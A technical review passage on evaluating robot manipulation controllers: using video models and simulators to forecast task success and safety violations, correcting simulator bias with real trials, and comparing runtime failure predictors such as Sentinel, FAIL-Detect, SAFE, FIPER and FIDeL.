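The Gemini Robotics Team also used the video model to look for harmful behavior. The researchers generated pairs of scenes and instructions, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select those with a hazard and an ambiguity that the controller could resolve only by using both the image and the instruction. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was to grab the block quickly. In the video, the gripper touched the hand. In another, a pair of scissors lay on an open laptop and the instruction was to close the laptop. In the video, the robot closed it without moving the scissors, which could have broken the screen.

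The researchers then recreated both scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. A video model can therefore reveal a violation before any physical run, which is useful because testing the first scene with a real hand could injure someone.

However, two examples are too few to estimate a violation rate. The paper does not report how many scenes the team tested, what share of them led to unsafe behavior in the video, or what share of those unsafe behaviors recurred on the robot. The team also chose scenes for their hazards, so even a complete count would overstate how often the robot would cause harm in ordinary use. To estimate how many violations the method misses, researchers would need to test the physical robot in scenes where the simulated robot behaved safely.

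*RedVLA* (2026) adds hazards to ordinary scenes and reports the share of runs in which a controller triggers the intended violation. It also reports how often at least one of several attempts triggers it, which can be much higher. These figures can be used to compare controllers in the same dangerous scenes. To estimate a violation rate in deployment, an engineer would still have to weight the scenes by how often they occur there.

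Forecasts of success can't replace forecasts of violations. In the invented results for the mug task, success fell by 35 points after the shift while the violation rate barely changed. Closing the laptop on the scissors would count as a success if the evaluator checked only whether the laptop was closed. RoboART's hardware trials measured grasping, so the steady success rate with a person nearby doesn't show that the arm kept a safe distance. To forecast violations, evaluators would need to check every simulated run, including the successful ones, against safety constraints.

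### Invented successes

Veo's success forecasts were low, but many later studies found that video models are too optimistic. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction said that a humanoid robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed it succeeding. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that a video model can turn a missed grasp into a successful lift, which inflates the forecast success rate.

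Errors like these are especially misleading for poor controllers, which fail more often and so give a model more failures to mistake for successes. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest versions of a controller, making the gap between weak and strong versions look smaller. If the same happens with violations, a video model would make the most dangerous controllers look safer than they are.

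In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly measured the bias toward predicting success. They altered the robot's motions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening its grip or making it release an object early, then ran the altered motions to see which failed. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a world model predicted success for about 80% of 484 actual failures, scoring them above the 0.5 cutoff.

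The researchers then trained the model on similar altered runs, both failed and successful. The share of failures scored as successes fell to 30%, but the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Overall, the model got better at telling them apart. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 74% of the time, up from about half, the chance level, before this training.

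On the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, the original model had the opposite bias and scored 99% of successes as failures. The extra training, which used no altered runs from those tasks, barely changed this. The direction of the error can change with the task, so an engineer can't shift every forecast by the same amount to correct it.

*DreamTrue* (2026) also trained a model on altered actions and reduced the average error in its predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The test compared the model's videos with a physics simulator, so it doesn't show how well the model would forecast results on a physical robot.

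### How well rankings hold up

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein et al., 2026) tested a video model against real runs of seven controllers. Four cleared a table, putting utensils in one bin and trash in another. The other three did the reverse, a task missing from the video model's training data. The correlation between the model's results and the real ones fell from 0.984 on the familiar task to 0.870 on the reversed one, and the rank-violation score rose from 0.022 to 0.171. The room and objects stayed the same, so a larger change might reduce accuracy further.

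The system can also detect when a video has stopped following the controller's commands. After generating each short clip, the same model estimates the motions that would have produced it and compares them with the commanded ones. If the command was to move left but the video shows the arm moving right, the system ends the run. Without this check, the correlation across all seven controllers fell from 0.929 to 0.871.

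These correlations partly reflect how the researchers combined their data. They scored each controller on following the instruction, lifting objects and placing them, then calculated one correlation over all the scores. Most controllers were far better at following the instruction than at placing objects. Based on the published success rates, a forecast that predicted the average score on each measure for every controller would have a correlation of about 0.79 on the familiar task and 0.74 on the reversed one, even though it could not tell any two controllers apart.

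*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing five controllers within each task and averaging over 20 simulated tasks. The best of the seven world models had a correlation of only 0.597, and two had negative correlations. Random variation between runs can't explain these low correlations, because a second set of runs in the original simulator had a correlation of 0.942 with the first. Veo was not among the seven models.

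The table compares these results with others. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on recordings of a robot handling objects without supervision. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gave its model the recorded actions from each real run.

| Study | Forecasts compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The Gemini Robotics Team, one controller under four changes | Physical robot | 0.86 |
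| *PlayWorld* | Physical robot | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld*, three controllers on four tasks | Physical robot | 0.95 |
| Tseng and colleagues, familiar task | Physical robot | 0.984 |
| Tseng and colleagues, reversed task | Physical robot | 0.870 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, recorded actions | Physical robot | 0.983 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best of seven models | Physics simulator | 0.597 |

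The 0.983 result used actions the controller had already chosen, so it is not the kind of forecast an engineer needs. In a new scene, the controller would respond to the generated images, and errors in those images could change its next actions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a model tuned on familiar controllers may misrank a new controller that moves into unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

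Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify small changes that cause a controller to fail, which is what matters most for a forecast under new conditions. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes with very different success rates in the simulator. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

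Overall, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. The researchers had selected pairs with large changes, which leave more room to understate than to overstate, and this may partly explain the figure. The models also often got the direction wrong. Even the best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in only 69% of pairs that differed in an object's position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

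The models also mispredicted how controllers fail. In a task that involved sorting blocks by size, 66% of one controller's simulated runs failed while it was grasping the smallest block, and 16% failed while it was placing a block. One world model predicted 6% and 46%. This difference matters for safety because a robot can drop a block on something while placing it, but not if it never picked the block up.

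### What the images leave out

Neither RoboART nor a video model can detect a change that the cameras don't show. RoboART would give the same forecast for a full mug and an empty one that look alike, and a video model would have to predict the mug's motion without information about its weight. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using a physics simulator for such cases, because it lets an engineer set an object's mass directly.

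Generated images can also contain objects that aren't in the real scene. In one of the Gemini Robotics Team's videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. If a video model adds a hand, it could produce a false violation, and if it removes one, it could hide a real violation. RoboART edits each camera's image separately, so a laptop might appear in different places in the overhead and wrist views. Its lighting edits also leave the shadows unchanged.

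Failures in long tasks are even harder to forecast. RoboART uses only the first image of a run, so it can't account for a person who reaches across the table later. The Veo videos last eight seconds. Tseng and colleagues' videos last about 20 seconds, and the team expects errors to build up in longer ones. Current video models are therefore least suited to long tasks, which had the highest share of runs with violations in SafeManip.

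Finally, a video shows where the gripper goes but not how hard it presses. A light touch on the hand and a crushing grip might look almost the same, and a program couldn't check a 200-newton limit from the video. Video models also have particular difficulty with contact between objects, and most of the harm in the mug task would happen during contact. A physics simulator at least calculates a force, even if the value is imprecise.

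### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Engineers can correct a biased simulator by running the robot in a random sample of the simulated scenes. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the following estimate:

corrected success rate = average over all simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired runs

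Suppose the arm succeeds in 55% of 760 simulated scenes. An engineer recreates 60 of these scenes with the real robot, which succeeds in 70% of them, compared with 60% in simulation. The simulated success rate is therefore 10 percentage points too low in these scenes, and adding 10 points to the original 55% gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even if the simulator is poor. The scenes must be a random sample of the conditions the engineer cares about, so trials with the old shelf are not reliable evidence about the new one. The interval is narrower than one from real trials alone only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. A simulator that is always 10 points too low is therefore more useful than one that is right on average but wrong about individual scenes.

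Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy with 60 real objects, each at five starting positions, and up to 700 additional simulated objects. Adding the simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. This saved roughly 25% of the physical trials needed to reach the same precision without simulation. The simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the requirement of a common random sample held only approximately.

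In a test with π0, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, and the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by about 20%. With an easier set of starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of trials. The experiments used a physics simulator, but the formula would also work with a video model. The correction accounts for a consistent bias, so it could make low forecasts like Veo's usable if the errors were similar from scene to scene.

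*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) removes the need to pair each real trial with a simulated one. For every possible success rate, the program tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that rate before each real trial. If the rate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The program therefore rules out every rate whose gambler reaches $20, and the remaining rates form a 95% confidence interval.

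For example, to test a success rate of 50%, the gambler might place bets that multiply the money by 1.5 after a success and by 0.5 after a failure. Eight successes in a row would turn $1 into $25.63 and rule out 50%. If simulations suggest that the true rate is about 90%, the gambler can bet more aggressively, multiplying the money by 1.8 after a success and by 0.2 after a failure. Six successes in a row would then rule out 50%. An inaccurate simulator leads to worse bets and a wider interval, but the 5% limit still holds because only real trials change the gambler's money.

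An engineer can also stop testing at any time without invalidating the result. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the method's intervals were about 52% narrower than those from existing methods, or 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. These figures include tests on artificial data as well as robots.

When an engineer mainly wants to know where a controller fails, choosing the real trials one at a time can be more efficient. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* did this for combinations of table height, camera position and object position, and used 2,331 physical trials to check the results. With a limit of 100 trials, it typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than random testing. But these trials are not a random sample, so the engineer can't simply use them in either method above to get a valid interval.

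Both methods could also estimate a violation rate if evaluators scored each real trial for safety instead of task success. But for rare violations, even a perfect simulator would not reduce the number of real trials much. When the goal is to rule out a violation rate of 1%, the most aggressive bet multiplies the gambler's money by only 1/0.99 after each clean run, so reaching $20 takes 299 clean runs. The rule of three requires 300 without any simulator.

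## Predicting failure while the robot is running

Tests and forecasts estimate how often a controller will fail in given conditions, but an operator may also want a warning that the current run is going wrong. A failure predictor can compute a score from the controller's successive plans, the camera images, the activity inside the network or the commands sent to the arm. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

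Many studies of failure predictors report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. A predictor that catches 90% of failures and raises no alarm in 70% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 80%. One that always raises an alarm, or never does, gets 50%. Others report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing also gives an AUC of 50%.

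### Disagreement between successive plans

A controller often computes a new action chunk before the arm has finished the old one, so the two chunks overlap in time and can conflict. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) uses these conflicts in Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies.

A single pair of chunks can differ by chance, so Sentinel samples many chunks at each step and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets where the chunks overlap in time. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

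In a simulated task, two mobile arms had to close a box that varied in size and shape. STAC, this part of Sentinel, caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 94% of the successes. It flagged 7% of the successful runs with an altered box, while three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the images looked flagged all of them.

STAC misses failures in which the controller consistently follows a bad plan, such as carrying the mug to the wrong shelf. In tests dominated by these failures, it caught only 44%. Sentinel therefore also gives a vision-language model video of the run, a description of the task and the time remaining, and asks it whether the robot is making progress. This check raised the detection rate to 93%, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a physical robot pushing a chair, the combined system caught all ten failures and raised one false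 alarm in ten successful runs. With so few failures, its true detection rate could be as low as about 74%.

The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because they expect urgent hazards to come from erratic motion, while a robot's failure to make progress can be detected more slowly. But an arm that moves smoothly and consistently into somebody's hand would not trigger STAC, and the slower check would probably come too late. The researchers also state that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

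### Unfamiliar observations

FAIL-Detect looks for observations unlike those in successful runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to score how unfamiliar an observation is, and got the most consistent results from one called logpZO. It uses a flow-matching network that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output. If each observation is described by 100 numbers, the score is usually close to 100 for a familiar observation and tends to be larger for an unfamiliar one. The threshold for raising an alarm changes during the run, because the normal score may be different when the robot is reaching for a mug than when it is carrying it.

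The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. In some simulated runs, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through. With whichever score worked best on each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. An engineer who had to choose a score in advance would probably do worse. The logpZO score took at most 0.04 seconds per step to calculate, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled chunks. In simulation, STAC also usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished.

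When the physical robot was given a crumpled towel or one of a new color, FAIL-Detect sometimes flagged almost every run, including successes. Thresholds set in one condition may not suit another, and a method called SAFECAST addresses this problem. Xu and colleagues observed that successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Because a smooth run can still hurt somebody, relabeling them this way would make the labels reflect the quality of the motion rather than its safety.

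FAIL-Detect's alarms often coincided with a visible mistake, such as a part slipping out of the gripper or two arms dropping a hammer between them. This makes the alarms easy to interpret but leaves little time to act. For example, if the alarm sounds as a mug of coffee slips, the coffee may reach a nearby laptop before the arm can respond.

### The controller's hidden states

Before a VLA model outputs a motion, it represents the scene, the instruction and the robot's state as long lists of numbers called hidden states. *SAFE* (2025) found that the hidden states from failing runs tend to cluster together, even across different tasks. SAFE therefore trains a small network to turn the hidden states from the model's last layer into a failure score. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Another uses an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

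Unlike Sentinel and FAIL-Detect, SAFE needs recordings of failed runs for training, but one predictor can cover many tasks. It was trained on some tasks and tested on others in simulation, using OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST. On the unseen tasks, SAFE's step-by-step version had an average AUC of 78.0%, compared with 73.9% for the best alternative. On the training tasks, SAFE was only about one point ahead.

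SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step because the controller has already computed the hidden states. Methods that compare several sampled chunks are slower. Sampling ten chunks instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. However, SAFE needs the hidden states, so it can't monitor a commercial controller whose maker provides only its motions.

*EqC* uses a different internal signal. Its controller refines a noisy chunk in small steps, each of which should raise a learned quantity called energy. Training determines how much more energy the controller should gain from each point in the refinement onward. If the actual gain keeps deviating from this pattern over several chunks, the system alerts a person to take over.

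### The emitted actions

ActProbe uses only the commands that the controller sends to the robot, so it also works when the controller's internals are inaccessible. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, calculate two numbers from each chunk:

- **Disagreement with the previous chunk**, averaged over the moments that both chunks cover. If the old chunk placed the gripper at 10 cm and then 12 cm, and the new one places it at 11 cm and then 15 cm, the mean squared difference is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5.
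- **The size of the commands**, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Commands of 3 and 4 give a size of 5. Unusually large corrections often come before a failure.

A small network combines these numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task. It has about 24,000 adjustable parameters and takes about 3 milliseconds per chunk. It needs only the chunk the controller would output anyway, so it doesn't require repeated sampling as STAC does.

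On unseen tasks, using only scores from the first quarter of each run to separate failures from successes, ActProbe averaged an AUC of 73.8%, compared with 64.8% for the step-by-step version of SAFE. Failed runs usually continue until the time limit, so their first quarter tends to last longer than that of successful runs, which gives the score more time to rise. This may account for part of both methods' accuracy.

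ActProbe did much worse on a physical humanoid after training in simulation on a different robot. It was right in 11 of 24 runs across two picking tasks, compared with five for SAFE and one for a version of STAC. A detector that raised alarms at random in half the runs would have been right in about 12.

Predictions of task failure can still save time during training. While training a controller by trial and error in simulation, Huang and colleagues used ActProbe to stop runs that were likely to fail. The controller reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. Task outcome is the right label for this purpose because a failed simulated run only wastes computing.

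### Requiring two signals at once

A robot can still succeed when its controller's plan is uncertain or its observations are unfamiliar. The controller may, for example, be uncertain only briefly before choosing a good path. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the scores for uncertainty and unfamiliarity are both high. FIPER is meant to separate real failures from unfamiliar situations that the controller can handle, and it uses only successful runs for training.

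The first score comes from **random network distillation**, which, like RoboART, uses the controller's own embedding of the current observation. A network with fixed random weights turns this embedding into another list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs. The two outputs are close for familiar observations and usually further apart for unfamiliar ones, so the distance between them measures novelty.

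The second score, **action-chunk entropy**, measures how scattered the planned gripper positions are across many chunks that FIPER samples from the same observation. Variance would be misleading. Suppose four sampled plans pass 10 cm to the left of the laptop and four pass 10 cm to the right. The controller has two clear options, but the variance is 100 cm². If the eight plans were instead spaced evenly from 7 cm left to 7 cm right, the controller would have no clear preference, but the variance would be only 21 cm².

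Entropy ranks these cases more usefully. FIPER divides the possible positions into bins and calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of plans in each bin. With 2 cm bins and base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 for the two clear options and 3 for the eight scattered plans. FIPER then sums the entropies over all future moments in the chunk.

FIPER then sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so a single odd image is less likely to set off an alarm. Using only the current step caused many more false alarms. Summing all scores since the start of the run, as STAC does, delayed the alarms. Römer and colleagues conclude that it identifies failed runs mainly because they last longer.

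They tested FIPER in three simulated environments and two physical ones:

| Environment | Task | What the researchers changed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, simulated | Push two blocks into boxes of the same color | Block sizes, box positions | 66% |
| Stacking, simulated | Stack three blocks | Block sizes, target position | 73% |
| PushT, simulated | Push a T-shaped block to a target | The block's shape and size | 71% |
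| Pretzel, physical | Fold a rope into a pretzel shape | The rope's starting position and twist | 85% |
| PushChair, physical | Push a chair to a target | The chair's starting position and angle | 96% |

FIPER averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. Its clearest advantage was on the two physical tasks, while another method did slightly better in sorting and stacking. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its performance across these same environments, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

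The results also depend on how the engineer sets the threshold and combines the scores. The warning time below is a percentage of the time limit, averaged over the failures that each version caught:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successes | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Set separately for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Band fitted to whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
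| Either score is high | One constant value | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Set separately for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The 91% detection rate therefore came with false alarms in about a third of successful runs. The target was between 1% and 10%, but a threshold set separately for each step does not bound the false alarm rate for a whole run. The band and the constant value do bound it, but not under changed conditions, where many of the test runs took place.

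Römer and colleagues suggest using a constant threshold and letting either signal trigger a warning when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items. In their tests, this version caught slightly more failures than the main one and warned earlier, but it interrupted more than half of the successful runs. It also misses failures in which neither score is high. If a controller has learned to move quickly past people in a familiar room, both the observation and the plan may look normal just before the arm hits somebody.

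### Filtering out harmless anomalies

FIDeL first looks for anything unusual and then uses a vision-language model to judge whether it matters. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, give these steps:

1. Divide each image from a few dozen demonstrations into patches. For each moment in the task, store the average and the usual variation of the visual features in each patch.
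2. During a run, calculate the cost of matching the current patches to the stored ones, using a method called optimal transport. Take the stored moment with the lowest cost as the current stage of the task, so that a slow run does not look abnormal just because it is slow.
3. Compare each patch with its own conformal threshold. If too many patches exceed their thresholds, flag an anomaly.
4. Give the vision-language model the task description, the current image, a demonstration image from the same stage and a heatmap of the unusual areas. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

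BotFails, a dataset released with FIDeL, covers ten household and industrial tasks such as setting a table, pouring coffee and soldering. FIDeL's anomaly score had an AUC of 70.5% on this dataset, compared with 65.2% for logpZO. With the vision-language model added as a filter, FIDeL improved failure-detection accuracy by 17.38% over existing methods. The filter removed false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures.

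The harmless anomalies included a person walking in the background, and the failures included a spilled cup. Both classifications seem reasonable, but Rolland and colleagues define a failure as something that threatens the task, so the filter could classify a hand beside the mug as harmless if the arm can still reach the shelf. An engineer can also exclude parts of the image from the check, which would be unsafe if people might enter those areas.

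The engineer could easily ask the vision-language model about harm instead of task failure, since the engineer already writes the task description. But the answers might not be reliable, because such models missed many unsafe runs in *SafeCasa*.

### Comparing accuracy, speed and access

| Method | What it reads | Needs failed runs for training? | Needs the controller's internals? | Main computing cost |
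|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Sampled chunks and video | No | No, but it must sample many chunks | 1.45 s per step with 256 chunks, and 14 s for GPT-4o |
| FAIL-Detect | Image features and robot state | No | Not necessarily | Up to 0.04 s per step |
| SAFE | Hidden states | Yes | Yes | Under 1 ms per step |
| ActProbe | Emitted chunks | Yes | No | About 3 ms per chunk |
| FIPER | Embeddings and sampled chunks | No | Yes, the image encoder | Sampling a batch of chunks at each step |
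| FIDeL | Camera images | No | No | Patch matching, plus a vision-language model after each anomaly |

The accuracy figures above come from different robots and tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with its own, Hide-and-Seek, on the same VLA models. The table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, in percent. VLABench is another simulated benchmark.

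| Method | OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 | π0 on LIBERO-10 | π0.5 on VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 62.4 | 49.0 | 59.1 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 60.4 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| Random network distillation | 50.9 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| logpZO | 54.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| SAFE, step-by-step version | 77.5 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 83.4 | 89.2 | 71.3 |

Methods trained to recognize failures did best on LIBERO-10, but SAFE fell behind logpZO on VLABench. The comparison tested FIPER's two scores separately rather than FIPER itself. It also used only ten sampled action chunks per step, which may have put STAC and action-chunk entropy at a disadvantage.

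Hide-and-Seek improves on SAFE mainly through its training. SAFE and ActProbe label every step with the run's outcome, so if the arm grasps a carrot well and then drops it, they treat the good grasp as part of the failure. Hide-and-Seek instead requires the highest failure score in a failed run to exceed the highest in a successful one. It also finds where the failed run's score rises most sharply and encourages higher scores after that point than before it. This raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with labeling every step alike. Hide-and-Seek took 0.001 seconds per step, while a less accurate vision-language model took 2.3 seconds.

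*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) ranked the signals differently. It tested π0.5 in 6,000 simulated runs with altered positions, surroundings or objects. Action-chunk entropy had an average AUC of 84.3% and random network distillation 73.6%. The paper's own method, which makes small random changes to the controller's weights and measures how much its planned actions change, had an AUC of 86.6%. But when a black cup replaced a green one in a test on a physical robot, random network distillation was best, with an AUC of 94.8%, and action-chunk entropy was worst, with 71.6%. These results don't support a general ranking, so engineers should compare the methods on their own robot and tasks.

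Warning times are also hard to compare, because some studies measure them in seconds, others as a share of the run and others as a share of the time limit. FIPER's tests used the same measure for every method, and alarms came on average after 30% of the time limit for FIPER, 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. These averages include only the failures each method caught, and they don't measure how much time remained before anything was dropped or struck.

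### When task outcome is the wrong label

Every method above treats a run as bad only if the robot doesn't finish its task, so an unsafe success counts as a run that needed no alarm. If the arm runs out of time waiting for the person to move, the run counts as one that needed an alarm, even though waiting was the safe choice.

A predictor trained on these labels can learn to give harmful actions a low failure score. SAFE's training objective lowers the score at every step of a successful run, including any step at which the arm hits someone's hand. FAIL-Detect and FIPER don't train on failed runs, but they set their thresholds using successful runs, which may include collisions.

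The 520 robot runs that people labeled for *SafeCasa* give an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a predictor matched FIPER's main result, with alarms in 91% of failures and 35% of successes, and suppose its alarms depended only on whether the task failed. We would then expect the following numbers:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 358 | 125 |
| Unsafe success | 41 | 14 |
| Benign failure | 79 | 72 |
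| Violating failure | 42 | 38 |

The predictor would catch 52 of the 83 unsafe runs (63%), but it would also raise alarms in 45% of the safe ones. About four in five alarms would occur in safe runs. Its balanced accuracy would be 78% for task failure and only 59% for safety violations.

A real predictor could do better than this if dangerous runs also tend to look unusual. For example, an arm that swerves between two plans may be more likely both to fail and to hit something, and an alarm may be justified on a jerky run that succeeds. The studies of these methods don't report how often their alarms came before a safety violation, so the size of this effect is unknown. Lee and Har gave the same failure label to physical runs that timed out and runs they stopped for safety, so their results don't show whether the methods caught the dangerous runs or the slow ones.

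*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested the connection directly, using simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. Signals from the agents' own decisions predicted collisions poorly, with AUCs from 30.1% to 67.3%. Several were below 50%, which means that the signal usually ranked collisions as less risky than safe steps. Distances measured with a depth camera were better predictors, with AUCs from 75.9% to 83.2%. The agents' recent movements gave AUCs from 86.2% to 98.1%, but mainly by identifying agents that were already stuck and kept pressing against an obstacle. By design, this signal can't predict the first contact in a new position.

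These agents move through buildings rather than handle objects, so the figures may not carry over to robot arms. The result still makes sense because a controller's confidence reflects how well its training determines the next action, not whether a person is in the way. Predicting a collision usually requires information about where the obstacle is.

### Labels for predicting violations

A violation predictor needs labels showing which constraint the robot broke and when, in successful runs as well as failed ones. The checks described earlier can supply these labels in simulation. Fan and colleagues plot the robustness of each constraint at every step. In one successful run, the contact force was excessive for at most one control step, while in another, an object the robot had pushed stayed out of place until the end. A single label for the whole run would not distinguish these cases or show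 when a warning would have been useful.

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor on labels of this kind. It defines a hazard as an event that risks damage or loss of control, which excludes an ordinary missed grasp. Body hazards include collisions, uncontrolled motion and an arm that gets stuck. Object hazards include dropping or toppling an object, or disturbing one that isn't part of the task. A program detects these events in simulation from contacts and positions, and people mark them in short recordings of physical robots.

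Each moment gets two labels for each type of hazard. The first states whether a hazard will occur within a fixed number of steps, τ. The second gives the time until the hazard as a fraction of τ, capped at 1. If τ is 40 and the arm hits a cupboard at step 100, the labels are:

| Step | Hazard within 40 steps? | Time to hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 1 |
| 70 | Yes | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| 90 | Yes | 10/40 = 0.25 |

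The labels don't depend on whether the robot later completes its task. The predictor estimates all four values from recent camera images, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the next proposed action. Hazards are rare, so Lou and colleagues took extra training examples from the moments before them.

They combined this predictor with a system that can return the arm to an earlier position. In simulation, the share of OpenVLA-OFT runs with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. This shows that hazards can fall sharply without a rise in task success, but not how much of the improvement came from the predictor. Another system, WAtcher, also predicts hazards instead of task failure.

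Even these labels leave out some kinds of harm. The LIBERO scenes used for training contain no people, so the predictor has no examples of hitting someone's hand. Its controller also decides only about once a second whether to intervene, so a hand moving at one metre per second could travel a metre between decisions.

A yes-or-no label can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Lyu and colleagues describe a run in which a robot successfully lifted a pot but moved its arm through a hot area. The arm crossed a forbidden boundary near the middle of the run and spent a long time close to the heat limit without triggering an immediate stop. For hazards like heat, the labels should record how long and how severe the exposure was.

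Engineers would also need to change how they set and test the threshold. To limit false alarms, they should calibrate it on runs that people or programs have judged safe, including harmless failures. To limit missed violations, they also need examples of violations. If they recorded 19 violations and set the threshold at the lowest peak score that any of them reached before the harm, the alarm would miss a similar new violation at most 5% of the time. Examples of a robot hitting a person's hand would have to come from simulation or a padded dummy, because nobody should be hit to collect data. When testing the threshold, engineers should count an alarm as correct only if it leaves the robot enough time to prevent the harm.

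## Setting alarm thresholds that hold when conditions change

An engineer who sets an alarm threshold from past runs assumes that new runs will be similar. Conformal prediction requires the past scores and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent runs under constant conditions meet this requirement, and some related runs do too. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of several moments from one car journey, which resemble each other but can each be exchangeable with calibration data from many other journeys.

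If somebody raises the shelf after 99 recorded runs of the mug task, the next score may be much more likely to rank among the highest, so the 5% limit on false alarms no longer applies.

### How a shift moves the scores

A shift can change the scores of successful and failing runs alike. Suppose successful runs score 10 on average and failing runs 15, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 then gives false alarms in 5% of successes. A bright lamp might add 2 points to every score, and a fogged lens might subtract 2:

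| Scores | False alarms in successful runs | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 80% |
| All 2 points higher | 26% | 97% |
| All 2 points lower | 0.4% | 44% |

Lower scores are the more dangerous change, because the operator hears fewer alarms and may conclude that the robot is doing well. The false-alarm rate stays below 5%, but the predictor misses more than half of the failures. Even in unchanged conditions it misses 20%, which the bound on false alarms does not prevent.

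Lee and Har set each predictor's threshold on 50 successful runs in familiar scenes, then used it unchanged on 12 groups of altered tasks. Their own method's balanced accuracy ranged from 61% to 90.5%. In one group with altered objects, action-chunk entropy had an AUC of 84.8% but a balanced accuracy of only 53.7%. Its scores still separated failures from successes fairly well, so the threshold was probably the main problem.

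Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calibrates on familiar runs and treats the resulting error rate as approximate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that a threshold can also become unreliable because of worn hardware, drifting sensors or changes in operators' behavior, which may be much harder to notice than a new lamp.

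### Early warnings for OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren tested whether a warning signal learned under one visual shift works under another. They labeled individual time steps instead of whole runs. In each failed run, a program logged the first moment when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, it logged the timeout. The warning period was the 20 steps just before that moment in training and the 15 steps just before it in testing.

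Their monitor is a linear classifier that reads OpenVLA's internal activity. After training on images partly covered by a black rectangle, it separated warning steps from other steps in failed runs with an AUC of 97.2%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the monitor, the AUC fell to 68.9%. Altering the colors caused no failures in 100 runs, so the researchers could not test detection under that change.

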